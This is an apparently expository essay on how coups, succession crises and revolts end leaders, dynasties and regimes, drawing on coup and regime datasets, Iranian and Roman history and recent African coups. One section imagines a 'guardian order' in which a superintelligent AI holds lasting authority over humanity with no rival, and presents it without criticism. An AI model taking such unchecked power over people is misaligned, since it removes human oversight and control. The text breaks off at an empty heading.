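# Coups, succession crises and revolts as causes of the end of regimes and dynasties

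## What can end, and who can end it

Coups, succession crises and revolts are the main ways in which rule ends from inside a country, while foreign conquest ends it from outside. In a coup, soldiers or other members of the state apparatus try, illegally and openly, to unseat the sitting executive. A succession crisis is a contest over who rules next, and it can start while the old ruler is still alive. In a revolt, people outside the ruling elite defy the government together, with or without weapons. Scholars disagree about which of these ended the most governments in the past, partly because they count different things. A tally is misleading if it mixes different kinds of ending, such as a king losing his throne to his son, a royal house losing the crown to a rival house, a general abolishing a constitution, and a country ceasing to exist.

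### Leaders, dynasties, regimes and states

The smallest thing that can end is one leader's time in office. Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, hoping to end the secular regime he led. Hosni Mubarak, an officer and party official from Sadat's inner circle, quickly replaced him, and the same group kept ruling by the same rules. Geddes, Wright and Frantz use the case in *New Data Set* to introduce their records of autocracies since the Second World War, in which only about 45% of leadership changes also ended the regime.

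A dynasty is a line of rulers from one family, and it can end while the state continues. Officers killed King Alexander Obrenović of Serbia in 1903, and Peter Karađorđević, from a rival family, took the throne. *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), the guide to a dataset of leaders since 1789, uses "dynasty" only for offices that are officially dynastic, which excludes the Nehrus and the Bushes.

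Regimes are harder to see because they are sets of rules. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) defines a regime as the rules that are essential for selecting political leaders and keeping them in power. These rules may be written or unwritten, and where the two conflict, the paper uses the rules followed in practice. If a constitution provides for elections but a circle of officers picks the president, selection by the officers defines the regime. A regime can therefore outlast many leaders, and it can also end while its leader stays in power. In January 1929, King Alexander I of Yugoslavia ended the old regime by suspending the constitution and making himself dictator, but he remained king.

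A state ends when it loses its independent existence through conquest, merger or break-up. The Soviet Union ceased to exist in law on 31 December 1991, though no foreign army had taken Moscow. Geddes and her co-authors note that five of the 16 communist states of 1988, including the Soviet Union, disappeared within a few years.

### Who does the ending

Insiders are people who already hold some of the state's power. In Uganda in 1971, an insider, General Idi Amin, ousted the civilian president, Milton Obote. Most observers call this a change of regime because, although one autocrat followed another, the ethnic make-up of the ruling group changed and the army replaced the party.

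Rival heirs have both a claim to the throne and followers. Two families contested the princely throne of Serbia through much of the nineteenth century. The National Assembly removed the Obrenović prince in 1842 and elected a Karađorđević, then removed him in 1858 and brought back an Obrenović.

The wider population can also end a regime. The February Revolution of 1917 brought down the Russian monarchy, though elites also took part in the last step. The parliament, the Duma, formed a provisional government in defiance of an imperial decree dissolving it. In such mixed cases, Djuve and colleagues record every process that contributed and, separately, the one they judge most important. For the end of the monarchy in March 1917, they chose the uprising.

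Foreigners ended the next case almost alone: Germany and its allies invaded Yugoslavia in April 1941 and broke it up.

An ending is internal if members of the polity, whether courtiers or crowds, mainly brought it about, and external if another state or a foreign army did. (Djuve and colleagues draw the line differently in their introduction, counting coups and popular protests as "outside forces" because they come from outside the regime.) Some cases are hard to classify. In November 1918, with Serbian and Allied troops in the country, an assembly in Montenegro voted to join the new Kingdom of Serbs, Croats and Slovenes. Critics have long complained that the assembly did not represent Montenegrins. Djuve and colleagues classified the change as a transition directed from within, but said in their notes that others would call it a Serbian intervention.

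Datasets of leaders usually class a removal as foreign only where another state acts directly, as by invasion. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a dataset that applies this rule to the effective leader of each independent state from 1875 to 2004, and *Archigos* version 4.1 extends the coverage to the end of 2015. If foreigners sponsor a coup and local soldiers carry it out, the exit is labelled "irregular", just as it is after a purely domestic coup. Chatterton and colleagues adopt the rule and also count a leader's death in battle in a foreign war as an irregular exit. Treating all irregular exits as internal therefore means counting some with foreign involvement as domestic.

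### Iran, 1925 to 1979

Iran's older dynasties fell to both outsiders and insiders. According to a CIA history, invading Afghans overthrew the Safavids in 1722, while the Qajars lost power to Reza Khan, a colonel in the army's Cossack Division, who seized control in a coup and in 1925 deposed them and became Shah. His family, the Pahlavis, reigned until 1979.

*IRAN*, a country report from the Center for Systemic Peace, which scores governments on how democratic they are, covers the events from 1941 to 1979. British and Soviet forces invaded on 25 August 1941, fearing that Reza Shah would supply oil to Germany, and forced him to abdicate on 16 September. His son Mohammad Reza, aged 21, became Shah the next day and agreed to rule as a constitutional monarch. Parliament gained power during and after the occupation. In 1951 it elected Mohammad Mosaddegh prime minister and nationalised the oil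 industry, against the wishes of most monarchists. On 19 August 1953 soldiers loyal to the Shah ousted Mosaddegh. The Shah, who had fled three days earlier, returned and ruled without restraint until mass protest drove him out in January 1979.

Geddes and colleagues count Pahlavi Iran as one regime, because a shah made the basic decisions with a small group of advisers he chose, his son inherited the position, and only the revolution changed who could rise to the top. Djuve and colleagues, in their Historical Regimes Data, divide the period into three regimes, with breaks in 1941 and 1953. They date the first break to 16 November, two months after the abdication, but this does not affect the count. They place the second break in 1953 because Mosaddegh's government had an elected prime minister with real power and the personal monarchy that followed did not. They rely on Gasiorowski (1987),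 *The 1953 Coup d'état in Iran*, which calls Mosaddegh's government the last popular, democratically oriented one to hold office in the country.

The finer division seems to describe the years 1951 to 1953 better. It is hard to say that the Shah settled oil policy with his chosen advisers when parliament nationalised the oil over the monarchists' objections. But the coarser division also has some merit, since the family, the throne and much of the elite around it lasted through both breaks.

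In his 2012 book, the political scientist Milan Svolik distinguishes between threats to dictators from the masses and threats from the elites they rule with. He uses a third unit, the authoritarian spell, which is an unbroken run of years without democracy, however many dictators rule during it. Djuve and colleagues report that Svolik records their breaks as changes of leader within one continuous spell. His data begin in 1946, so they do not cover the events of 1941.

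| Unit | Endings, December 1925 to January 1979 | Who brought them about |
|---|---|---|
| Reigning monarch | 2 | Foreign armies (1941), revolt (1979) |
| Effective leader, by the rule of Goemans and colleagues | At least 3 | Foreign armies (1941), coup (1953), revolt (1979) |
| Dynasty | 1 | Revolt (1979) |
| Regime, Geddes and colleagues | 1 | Revolt (1979) |
| Regime, Djuve and colleagues | 3 | Foreign armies (1941), coup (1953), revolt (1979) |
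| Authoritarian spell, Svolik | 0 | |
| State | 0 | |

One dataset lists revolt as the cause of every Iranian regime's end, while a finer one lists one invasion, one coup and one revolt. The United States sponsored the coup, but the strict rule counts it as internal, so two of the three endings in the finer dataset are internal. Classifying the coup as foreign would reduce that to one of three.

The datasets differ on more countries than Iran. Across the country-years that both cover, Geddes and her co-authors count 487 regimes, made up of 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes, while Djuve and colleagues count 925. The difference arises mostly because Djuve and colleagues set a lower threshold for treating a change of rules as substantial. They also count short transitional regimes, such as the one that lasted about ten weeks between the Shah's flight and the proclamation of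 the Islamic Republic on 1 April 1979. They argue that leaving these out would make regimes look longer-lived than they were.

### Shares and rates

The number of deaths depends on how many rulers there were and how long they lasted, so the standard measure is a rate per 100 ruler-years. This is the number of endings of a given kind, divided by the total years that all the rulers in the sample spent in power, multiplied by 100. If 50 kings reign for an average of 20 years each, which makes 1,000 ruler-years, and insiders depose 30 of them, the rate is 3 per 100 ruler-years. This means that a king has about a 3% risk of losing his throne that way in any given year.

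A list of leaders gives the same weight to a president who lasted three weeks as to one who lasted 16 years, while counting ruler-years weights each by the time he was exposed to danger. The difference matters because time in office varies so much. Among the leaders that Goemans and colleagues list, the average stay was 1,523 days but the median was only 729. The bottom 5% lasted less than three weeks and the top 5% more than 16 years.

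The same arithmetic works for dynasties and regimes. In the post-war autocratic monarchies that Geddes and colleagues study, the yearly risk that a monarch would be ousted was about 5%, leaving aside natural deaths and foreign invasions, and the yearly risk that the monarchy itself would end was about 2%. Over ten years, if the risk stays constant, these come to roughly 40% for the monarch and 18% for the monarchy. For Iran, counting three endings in 53 years gives a rate of 5.7 per 100 regime-years, and counting one gives 1.9. That is far too little history to estimate anything from, but it shows that the choice of unit can triple the rate as well as change the cause.

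A cause's share of endings differs from its rate. The share is the proportion of all endings that the cause accounts for, and shares must add up to 100%, so one cause's share can rise merely because another cause becomes less common. If 20 reigns end in coups and 20 in foreign conquest over 1,000 ruler-years, coups have a share of 50% and a rate of 2 per 100 ruler-years. If the foreign threat then disappears and rulers get better at watching their generals, so that only 10 coups succeed in the next 1,000 ruler-years, the share of coups doubles to 100% even though their rate halves to 1 per 100 ruler-years.

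### A ruler with no foreign rivals

The distinction matters most for a guardian order, a form of rule that nobody has yet built. In a guardian order, a superintelligent AI holds lasting authority to protect humanity and has no rival of comparable power. Such an AI would be far more capable than any human at almost every kind of thinking, and it might be a single system or many copies.

Such an order would have no foreign enemy, so nothing like the invasion of 1941 could happen to it. Only endings from inside could resemble those of the past, which is why the historical record is worth consulting. The share of past endings that came from inside is of limited use, since in a guardian order that share would be 100% by definition. The yearly risk that each internal pathway carried for past rulers, and the conditions that produced that risk, are more useful.

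There are four competing views of why regimes and dynasties end. The first is that rulers fall mainly to insiders, the soldiers, ministers and relatives close enough to reach them. The second is that regimes are weakest at succession, when having no heir, or an impatient one, turns members of the elite against each other. The third is that revolts from below bring dynasties down, while palace intrigue only decides who holds the throne until then. The fourth is that war and foreign pressure are the underlying causes of many endings that seem internal.

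## The view that rulers fall to their own insiders

The best-known evidence for this view is Svolik's count, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, of how dictators lost power after the Second World War. It covers the 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by unconstitutional means. Svolik excluded interim leaders. He also excluded leaders who died naturally in office or gave way through an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession, because he wanted cases in which the ruler most plausibly left unwillingly.

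He could clearly establish how 303 of the 316 leaders fell. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68%. Popular uprisings brought down 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, so uprisings and public pressure together account for about a fifth. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

Svolik calls all 205 insider removals coups, using the word more broadly than usual to mean any forced removal of a leader by someone from the inner circle, the government or the repressive apparatus, whether or not soldiers take part. In his examples, Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, officers ousted Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana in 1966, and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali removed Habib Bourguiba of Tunisia in 1987. Khrushchev lost his post at a meeting of party leaders, without any fighting.

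Leaders who lasted only a few weeks may be easier to topple, so a list with many of them could be misleading. When Svolik counted only leaders who had spent at least a year in office, coups still outnumbered every other kind of exit. The tally does not give a yearly risk of overthrow. Because he left out natural deaths and constitutional exits, 68% is the insiders' share of forced exits only, and it does not show how many dictators died of natural causes.

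Assigning a single cause to each leader's fall also leaves out other causes. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania is Svolik's example of a ruler beaten by the masses. In December 1989 a crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on him at a rally his government had called. Protest had already spread across the country when the army refused to go on using force, and it is hard to say which of the two brought him down. In other cases officers move against a ruler whom protesters have already weakened, and a count with one cause per leader will tend to attribute the fall to the officers.

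Insiders seem to be the main danger to most dictators, but Svolik makes an exception for the most entrenched. Once a ruler has so much power that his allies can no longer credibly threaten him, he tends to leave office some other way. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign occupier brought down Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi.

### How Powell and Thyne count coups

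Svolik started with leaders and worked out how each one fell, whereas Powell and Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), started with coups, including those that failed. They define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt from within the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive.

A coup must target the chief executive. When a handful of Nepalese police revolted against their officers over poor rations, it was a mutiny because they did not challenge the prime minister. The plotters must belong to the state, but they need not be soldiers. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led an attempt in 1962 that failed because he could not win over the army. Powell and Thyne wanted such cases in the data because civilians in government often start a coup and the military later decides whether it will work, so a list restricted to soldiers would overrepresent successful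 coups. Foreigners may help, as the CIA did in Iran in 1953, but they may not be the main actors, so the Tanzanian army's overthrow of Idi Amin in 1979 was not a coup.

The word "overt" excludes plots and rumours. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, but Powell and Thyne leave the episode out because nobody had moved against the president. They exclude plots partly because the press often misses them. They also point out that governments have an incentive to invent or exaggerate plots to justify repression.

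Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The men who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 held power for three days, so their attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne admit that the seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They considered requiring the plotters to install a government of their own choosing, but then they would have to know what the plotters wanted. The officers who seized power in Mauritania in 2005, for instance, held elections and banned members of the military from standing.

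To build the dataset, Powell and Thyne combined 14 earlier lists and merged their entries into 1,259 alleged coups. Of these, 377 appeared in at least two lists with the same exact date and outcome. They could confirm only 73 of the other 882. They most often rejected an event because they found no evidence that it had happened (171 cases), because nobody had openly tried to take power (167), or because it was insurgent fighting (153). They added a few coups that were missing from the earlier lists and ended with 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, just under half, succeeded.

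The number of successes is probably more reliable than the number of failures, because a new head of government is hard to overlook. A small failed coup in a country with few foreign reporters could easily go unrecorded, and the *New York Times* supplies 77% of the sources that Powell and Thyne cite. To test for this, they checked whether the 171 events they could find no evidence for clustered in particular regions or years, and found no statistically significant pattern. Some of those events may still have been real failures, in which case coups succeed somewhat less than half the time.

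### The long decline

Coups were most common in the 1960s, with twelve succeeding in 1963 and twelve in 1966. Attempts rose again in the mid-1970s and the early 1990s, but to lower peaks. There were almost three dozen in the first decade of this century, compared with an average of about 75 a decade over the whole period. Africa had 169 of the 457 attempts, the Americas 145, the Middle East 72, Asia 59 and Europe 12. The success rate rose as attempts became rarer, and 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded.

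Zhu (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, gives later totals from the same data: 491 coup attempts since 1950, and 245 leaders removed. If Powell and Thyne did not revise the earlier years, there were 34 attempts after 2010, or about two and a half a year, compared with an average of seven and a half a year up to 2010. Zhu's data cover more than 12,000 country-years in countries of all kinds, including democracies, so there were roughly four coup attempts and two successful coups per 100 country-years.

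In *Coup leaders*, a dataset covering 1950 to 2020, Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) find that soldiers lead most coups and civilians only a few. High-ranking officers are the largest group of leaders, which fits Svolik's account of rulers falling to people close to them.

### Why the totals differ

Counts of coups since the war differ widely. The largest registry, the *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center, lists more than twice as many events as Powell and Thyne.

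| Dataset | Years | Successful | Failed | Plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, 2011 | 1950–2010 | 227 | 230 | Left out |
| Powell and Thyne's data, as cited by Zhu | 1950–2024 | 245 | 246 | Left out |
| Cline Center, version 2.1.3 | 1945–2023 | 443 | 352 | 205 |
| Cline Center, version 2.2.2 | 1945–early 2026 | 472 | 408 | 281 |

Part of the gap comes from how plots are counted. In Mali in August 2025 the junta arrested two generals and more than fifty other military personnel after a reported coup attempt, and in January 2026 Burkina Faso's junta blamed an exiled former ruler for a plot, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). A registry with a category for conspiracies can record such reports, while Powell and Thyne would require evidence that someone had acted on the plot.

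But the Cline Center still has 880 events without the plots, and the gap among successful coups is just as wide. The extra years explain only a little of the gap. Most of it must come from the Cline Center's broader definition, which also includes events that rebels started and seizures of power by sitting leaders.

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump broke into the United States Capitol as Congress met to certify his election defeat. The Cline Center classifies the attack as both a "dissident coup" and an "auto-coup", a term for a leader's own attempt to seize or keep power illegally. Under Powell and Thyne's rules it would not count as a coup, because the crowd did not belong to the state apparatus and was not trying to unseat the sitting president. They had already discarded 52 self-coups from the earlier lists for the second reason. Zhu keeps a separate list of self-coups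 in which leaders refused to hand over power when their terms required it, and finds 110 attempts between 1945 and 2024, of which 87 succeeded.

The registry has also grown faster than coups have occurred. Between versions 2.1.3 and 2.2.2 the Cline Center added 161 events. It found 66 of them by reviewing the events that Powell and Thyne had rejected, which it could do because they had published their full list of candidates with the reason for each rejection. Another 47 came from Colpus, a dataset that Chin, Carter and Wright introduced in 2021. Only 48 came from the Cline Center's annual review of possible new events. The number of conspiracies rose by 76 and the number of successful coups by 29. Because the count of conspiracies, the least certain events, changes most, a claim about how often rulers fell to coups should rest on the successes.

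### The run of coups since 2020

The long decline did not continue everywhere. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* (2025) lists ten successful coups in eight African countries between August 2020 and November 2025:

- Mali, in August 2020 and May 2021
- Guinea, in September 2021
- Sudan, in October 2021
- Burkina Faso, in January and September 2022
- Niger, in July 2023
- Gabon, in August 2023
- Madagascar, in October 2025, after weeks of protest
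- Guinea-Bissau, in November 2025

Africa has recently had nearly two coups a year, a little above its average of about 1.4 successful coups a year from 1950 to 2010, based on Powell and Thyne's figures. The recent rate is somewhat overstated because the period it covers begins and ends with a coup.

Two more attempts failed, including one in Benin in early December 2025, when soldiers seized the national television station and took the two most senior army officers hostage. Nigeria sent fighter jets, the regional bloc ECOWAS sent troops, and the government survived. In *Benin's failed coup*, published by Modern Ghana, the scholar who maintains the Colpus coup dataset thinks the intervention probably played an important part, and notes that Benin had not had a genuine coup attempt since January 1975.

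On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to Niger's junta leader, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, across the capital, Niamey, three years after he had taken power in a coup himself. Coup researcher Salah Ben Hammou writes in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that the soldiers reportedly included junior officers and frontline troops, who bore the burden of a war against jihadists that the junta had promised to win. allAfrica reported that the loyalists regained control only with help from Russia's Africa Corps. In both Benin and Niger, foreign troops helped to decide a contest that insiders had started.

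ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026) calls the fighting in Niamey a mutiny, while Ben Hammou calls it a coup. Powell and Thyne distinguish the two by whether the soldiers were trying to remove the ruler, and the fighting near the presidential palace and the state television station suggests that they were. Soldiers at Niger's Termit garrison had also rebelled in 2025, over living conditions and supplies, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. That looks like a mutiny because they did not try to overthrow the government.

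Powell and Thyne have listed the Niger attempt only tentatively and have announced substantial revisions to their whole dataset. If they accept it and the events in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin, adding those four to the totals in Zhu's thesis gives roughly 495 attempts and 247 successes from 1950 to November 2026.

One of those successes is in doubt. Guinea-Bissau's president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, announced his own overthrow three days after an election that both he and his rival claimed to have won. According to allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026), the opposition and civil society suspected him of arranging the coup to avoid defeat, though he has always denied this. If they were right, it began as a self-coup and does not belong on Powell and Thyne's list. Later events make their theory less convincing. In October 2026, after Embaló had said he would return and stand for president,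 the junta began purging his associates from the army and the government. On the first anniversary of the coup, it postponed elections until November 2028, according to Associated Press' *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026).

### Roman emperors

All of this evidence comes from the past eighty years. *Statistical reliability analysis for a most dangerous occupation* (2019), by the engineer Joseph Saleh, examines a much older case: the 69 rulers of the unified Roman Empire, from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in 395. Saleh used the statistical methods that engineers use to study when machine parts fail, and reports that 62% of the rulers died violently. Their risk of violent death was high in the first year of a reign, then fell, and rose again after about 12 years.

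The early danger is to be expected if new rulers have not yet secured their hold on the army and the court. The later rise is harder to reconcile with the idea that long-serving autocrats are safe from their allies, but about 43 violent deaths over four centuries are too few to rely on it heavily.

The 62% is also not the share of emperors killed by insiders, because it covers all violent deaths. These include deaths in battle, such as those of Decius and Valens fighting the Goths, and suicides such as Nero's, after provincial governors had rebelled and his guard had deserted him. The list of emperors also depends partly on who won these struggles, because a general who claimed the throne and lost was usually recorded as a usurper, and his death is not counted. The empire survived nearly all of these killings, and whether a dynasty ended depended on who took the throne next.

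### Reshuffles and changes of regime

The main objection to the insider view is that many coups are reshuffling coups, which replace the leader but leave the regime in place. Insiders could therefore remove many rulers while ending very few regimes.

The coup appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* uses the regime data of Geddes and colleagues to sort 78 successful coups against autocracies between 1970 and 2006. Of these, 40 replaced the leader but left the regime in place, and 38, or 49%, brought down the whole regime. About 45% of all leadership changes in post-war autocracies ended the regime, so a successful coup was only slightly more dangerous to a regime than the average change of leader.

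If one officer replaces another and the regime does not collapse, the coup counts as a reshuffle. This holds even if the new leader promises elections, since nobody can know at that point whether he will hold them. If he promises elections and also hands power to a civilian group, the coup counts as a change of regime. Five of the 78 coups took place in Bolivia between 1970 and 1981, and four of them were reshuffles that passed the presidency among generals. The coups in Afghanistan in 1973 and Ethiopia in 1974, by contrast, brought down monarchies.

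Failed coups are harder to classify than the 78 successful ones, because classifying a failure requires guessing what the plotters would have done. In April 1970, three Coast Guard ships shelled the palace of François Duvalier, the dictator of Haiti. The appendix classifies this as an attempt to change the regime, largely because Duvalier had shut the plotters' branch of the military out of power. In 1989, four officers kidnapped a later Haitian ruler, General Prosper Avril, and offered the presidency to another general. The appendix classifies this as an attempted reshuffle.

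How often rulers fall to insiders depends on who counts as an insider. Powell and Thyne count the fall of Jean-Bédel Bokassa of the Central African Republic in 1979 as a successful coup. The appendix describes it as a foreign invasion led by French paratroopers and leaves it out because the leader of the group that ousted Bokassa had already defected from the regime.

If about half of all insider removals ended the regime, Svolik's 205 would yield roughly 100 fallen regimes. Uprisings and pressure to democratise removed 62 leaders in his data, so insiders would still have ended more regimes even if all 62 of those removals also ended one. The estimate of 100 is crude and probably too high, because the 78 coups all involved at least one serving member of the military, whereas Svolik's 205 also include changes such as Khrushchev's replacement, which left the Soviet regime standing. Counting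 only removals that ended the regime therefore cuts the insiders' total by about half and may eliminate most of their lead.

The choice of unit has the opposite effect, because some of the 40 reshuffles would probably count as regime endings under Djuve and colleagues' lower threshold for regime change.

The 78 also do not include coups against elected governments, which usually end a regime because soldiers who remove an elected president also set aside the rules that put him in office. In Mali in 2020, Burkina Faso in January 2022 and Niger in 2023, soldiers overthrew elected presidents and set up military rule. The second coups in Mali and Burkina Faso look more like reshuffles. Colonel Assimi Goïta, who had led the first Malian coup, removed the civilian leaders of the interim government nine months later, and Captain Ibrahim Traoré replaced Lieutenant-Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba after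 Damiba had ruled Burkina Faso for eight months.

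## Why insiders turn on a ruler, and what rulers do about it

A dictator needs soldiers, officials and party leaders to govern, and the same people can remove him. Late in his life, President Hafez al-Assad of Syria assembled a group of old comrades-in-arms, businessmen and officials of the ruling Baath Party who would back his son Bashar as the next president. Svolik calls such a group a ruling coalition, meaning the people who support a dictator and, together with him, hold enough power for the regime to survive. His explanation of coups starts from the bargain between the ruler and his coalition.

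### A bargain that nobody can enforce

A ruler promises his allies a share of power in return for their support, but no court or other authority can make either side keep its word. When they fall out badly enough, they settle the dispute by force. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that about two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or conventions. Almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence.

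The ruler gains by taking more than his agreed share of power. He might dismiss a minister or give a friend command of the garrison in the capital. His allies can deter him only by threatening to overthrow him, which Svolik calls an allies' rebellion, after the baronial rebellion that Magna Carta recognised as a right in 1215. But a rebellion may fail, and the rebels may die. The allies also see only part of what the ruler does, so they can't always tell a routine appointment from the start of a takeover. An ally who doubts that a rebellion would succeed will usually accept a small loss of power rather than risk his life, which gives the ruler a reason to try. If he gets away with it, his allies are weaker, a rebellion is less likely to succeed, and he can take more next time.

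Svolik argues that this leads to one of two situations. In a contested autocracy, the allies can still threaten the ruler, so he has to bargain with them. In an established autocracy, he has taken so much power that they no longer can. Machiavelli drew a similar contrast between the king of France, who could not take away his barons' privileges without endangering himself, and the Ottoman sultan, whose ministers were his slaves. Stalin moved from the first situation to the second, taking office as first among equals and gaining so much power that after the purges he could decide the fate of any Soviet official. Svolik expects such a transition to be rare, because the ruler has to win several gambles in a row and could lose office on any of them.

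Once a ruler's allies are powerless, the remaining dangers are mostly foreign armies, crowds, illness and old age. That would explain why Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi did not fall to their inner circles, and how Fidel Castro could rule Cuba for half a century and then retire. But the argument is partly circular, because if a ruler looks secure for twenty years and his generals then overthrow him, he was never established in Svolik's sense. To test the claim, researchers would have to identify established autocrats before knowing how they left office.

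Some rulers accept a politburo or ruling council that limits them. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that such bodies make dictatorships more stable. Regular meetings under fixed rules let the ruler's allies see what he is doing, so they are less likely to rebel over a misunderstanding and will notice if he starts to ignore the rules. A shared past may also help. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, try to explain why regimes founded by rebels usually last so long. During a long war, rebel leaders have to give their commanders real control to win battles, and after victory these old comrades have reason to believe each other's promises.

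### Why the same grievances can produce no coup or a sudden one

Officers who all want the ruler gone still have to act together. In *Seizing Power*, Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 to explain why about half of coups fail. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. An officer who picks the losing side may be killed, so he cares a great deal about which side will win. According to a review in War on the Rocks, Singh rejects the common views that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of violent election, in which soldiers back the side they prefer.

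Suppose ten commanders have equal forces and equal grievances, and a coup succeeds if at least six of them join. Each commander's payoffs, in arbitrary units, are as follows.

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins | +10 (promotion) | −30 (prison or death) |
| He stays loyal | −10 (dismissal) | 0 |

With these numbers, joining is better only if he thinks the coup has more than a 60% chance of success. If he puts the chance at 20%, joining is worth −22 to him on average and staying loyal is worth −2, so he stays loyal. If all ten think this way, there is no coup. If something raises their estimate to 70%, while their grievances and weapons stay the same, joining is worth −2 and staying loyal −7, so all ten join and the ruler falls with almost no fighting.

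Each expectation is also self-fulfilling. Officers do what they expect the others to do, because a lone rebel would fail, while a lone holdout would lose his job when the other nine succeeded without him. Grievances still matter because they change how confident an officer must be of success before he joins. If the officers hated the ruler enough to value success at +30, a 43% chance would be enough. But a change in expectations can bring down a ruler in a day, even if his officers have hated him for years without moving against him.

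This is why plotters head for the radio or television station. They broadcast the message that "we have already succeeded", as Singh puts it in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*. A broadcast reaches all the officers at once, and each knows that the others have heard it. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces Singh's use of the idea to Michael Chwe's work. Singh calls the tactic "making a fact", which Australian Outlook describes as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides.

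The soldiers who seized Benin's national television station in December 2025 seem to have tried this, but they failed. A broadcast could do little to influence Nigeria's air force, because it was not waiting to see which side would win.

Singh also finds that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. This fits his theory, because other officers are more likely to believe a general who says the army is with him. But generals also command more troops, so the finding also fits the view that coups are battles.

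Plotters also have to guess how strong the ruler is. In a dictatorship, his supporters and enemies all praise him in public, so nobody knows how many people would defend him. Sudduth and Bell (2018) argue in *The Rise Predicts the Fall* that rulers who overthrew the previous regime by force have already shown that their supporters will take risks for them. They estimate that such rulers are three to five times less likely to be forced from power than those who came in through an irregular reshuffle among insiders. The protection doesn't last, because allegiances shift once the ruler is in office. It also does little against assassins, who don't need to defeat his supporters. The estimate doesn't separate the effect of rivals' beliefs from that of the coalition's actual strength, since a ruler with a strong coalition is harder to remove whatever his rivals think.

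### A guard strong enough to protect the ruler

In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the soldiers who protected the Roman emperor, killed the emperor Pertinax, who had ruled for less than three months. They then sold the throne to the highest bidder, a senator named Didius Julianus. Emperors relied on the guard for protection in Rome but kept most of their army on distant frontiers, so few other troops in the city could stop the guard if it turned on them.

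Political scientists call this problem the guardianship dilemma, because a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. On the usual view, the risk of a coup grows with the threats a ruler faces, because he has to build a stronger army to meet them. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that those threats also matter to plotters, since a general who seizes power must then defeat the ruler's enemies to keep it. The Praetorians removed one emperor but could not protect his successor, Julianus. Septimius Severus, who commanded legions on the Danube, marched on Rome within weeks. Julianus was deposed and killed, and Severus replaced the guard with men from his own legions.

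McMahon and Slantchev set out the general's choice in a formal model. His chance of winning any fight is his strength divided by his and his opponent's combined strength. Ruling the country is worth 1 to him, death or prison is worth 0, and his present position is worth something in between. A coup also lowers his payoff, whether or not it succeeds. If he stays loyal, he has to defeat only the threat from outside the government, which may be a foreign army or a domestic rebellion. If he rebels, he must first defeat the ruler's defences, whose strength the model sets at 1.

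In their illustrations, the general's position is worth 0.25 and a coup costs 0.30. Suppose that his strength is 4, which gives him an 80% chance of defeating the ruler's defences. His decision then depends on the size of the outside threat:

- **If the threat has a strength of 1**, he has an 80% chance of defeating it. A coup is worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.30 = 0.34 and loyalty is worth 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, so he rebels.
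- **If the threat has a strength of 4**, he has a 50% chance of defeating it. A coup is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.10 and loyalty is worth 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so he stays loyal.

A ruler who knows that the threat is small can prevent the coup by reducing the general's strength to about 2.2. At that strength, the general still has a 69% chance of defeating the threat. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always avoid a coup, though sometimes only by accepting a weaker defence.

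On their account, coups happen because generals often know more about the enemy than rulers do. If the ruler mistakes a small threat for a threat of 4 and gives the general a strength of 4, the general will see that the danger is small and rebel. If the ruler mistakes a threat of 4 for a small one and keeps the general's strength at 2.2, the general stays loyal but has only a 35% chance of defeating it.

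McMahon and Slantchev therefore expect the most coups in long periods of peace, when rulers and officers can disagree most about the danger, and the fewest in war. They cite two studies that find fewer coups during wars and crises, but this may be because soldiers at the front have fewer opportunities to seize the capital.

Some of McMahon and Slantchev's own examples fit their theory less well. Soldiers overthrew Mali's president, Amadou Toumani Touré, in March 2012 in the middle of a Tuareg rebellion, and Syria had eight successful coups between 1950 and 1970 while it faced Israel. McMahon and Slantchev use these cases to show that threats outlast rulers, but in both countries officers rebelled when the threat was serious. The model can explain this if the officers thought the danger was smaller than the ruler did. McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge that such disagreements are hard to measure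 directly, which also makes the theory hard to refute.

Soldiers can also abandon a ruler without a coup by refusing to defend him against a revolt, as the Romanian army eventually did in 1989. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because of this risk, since a competent army often survives a change of regime and so has less reason to save the old one.

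### How rulers try to prevent coups

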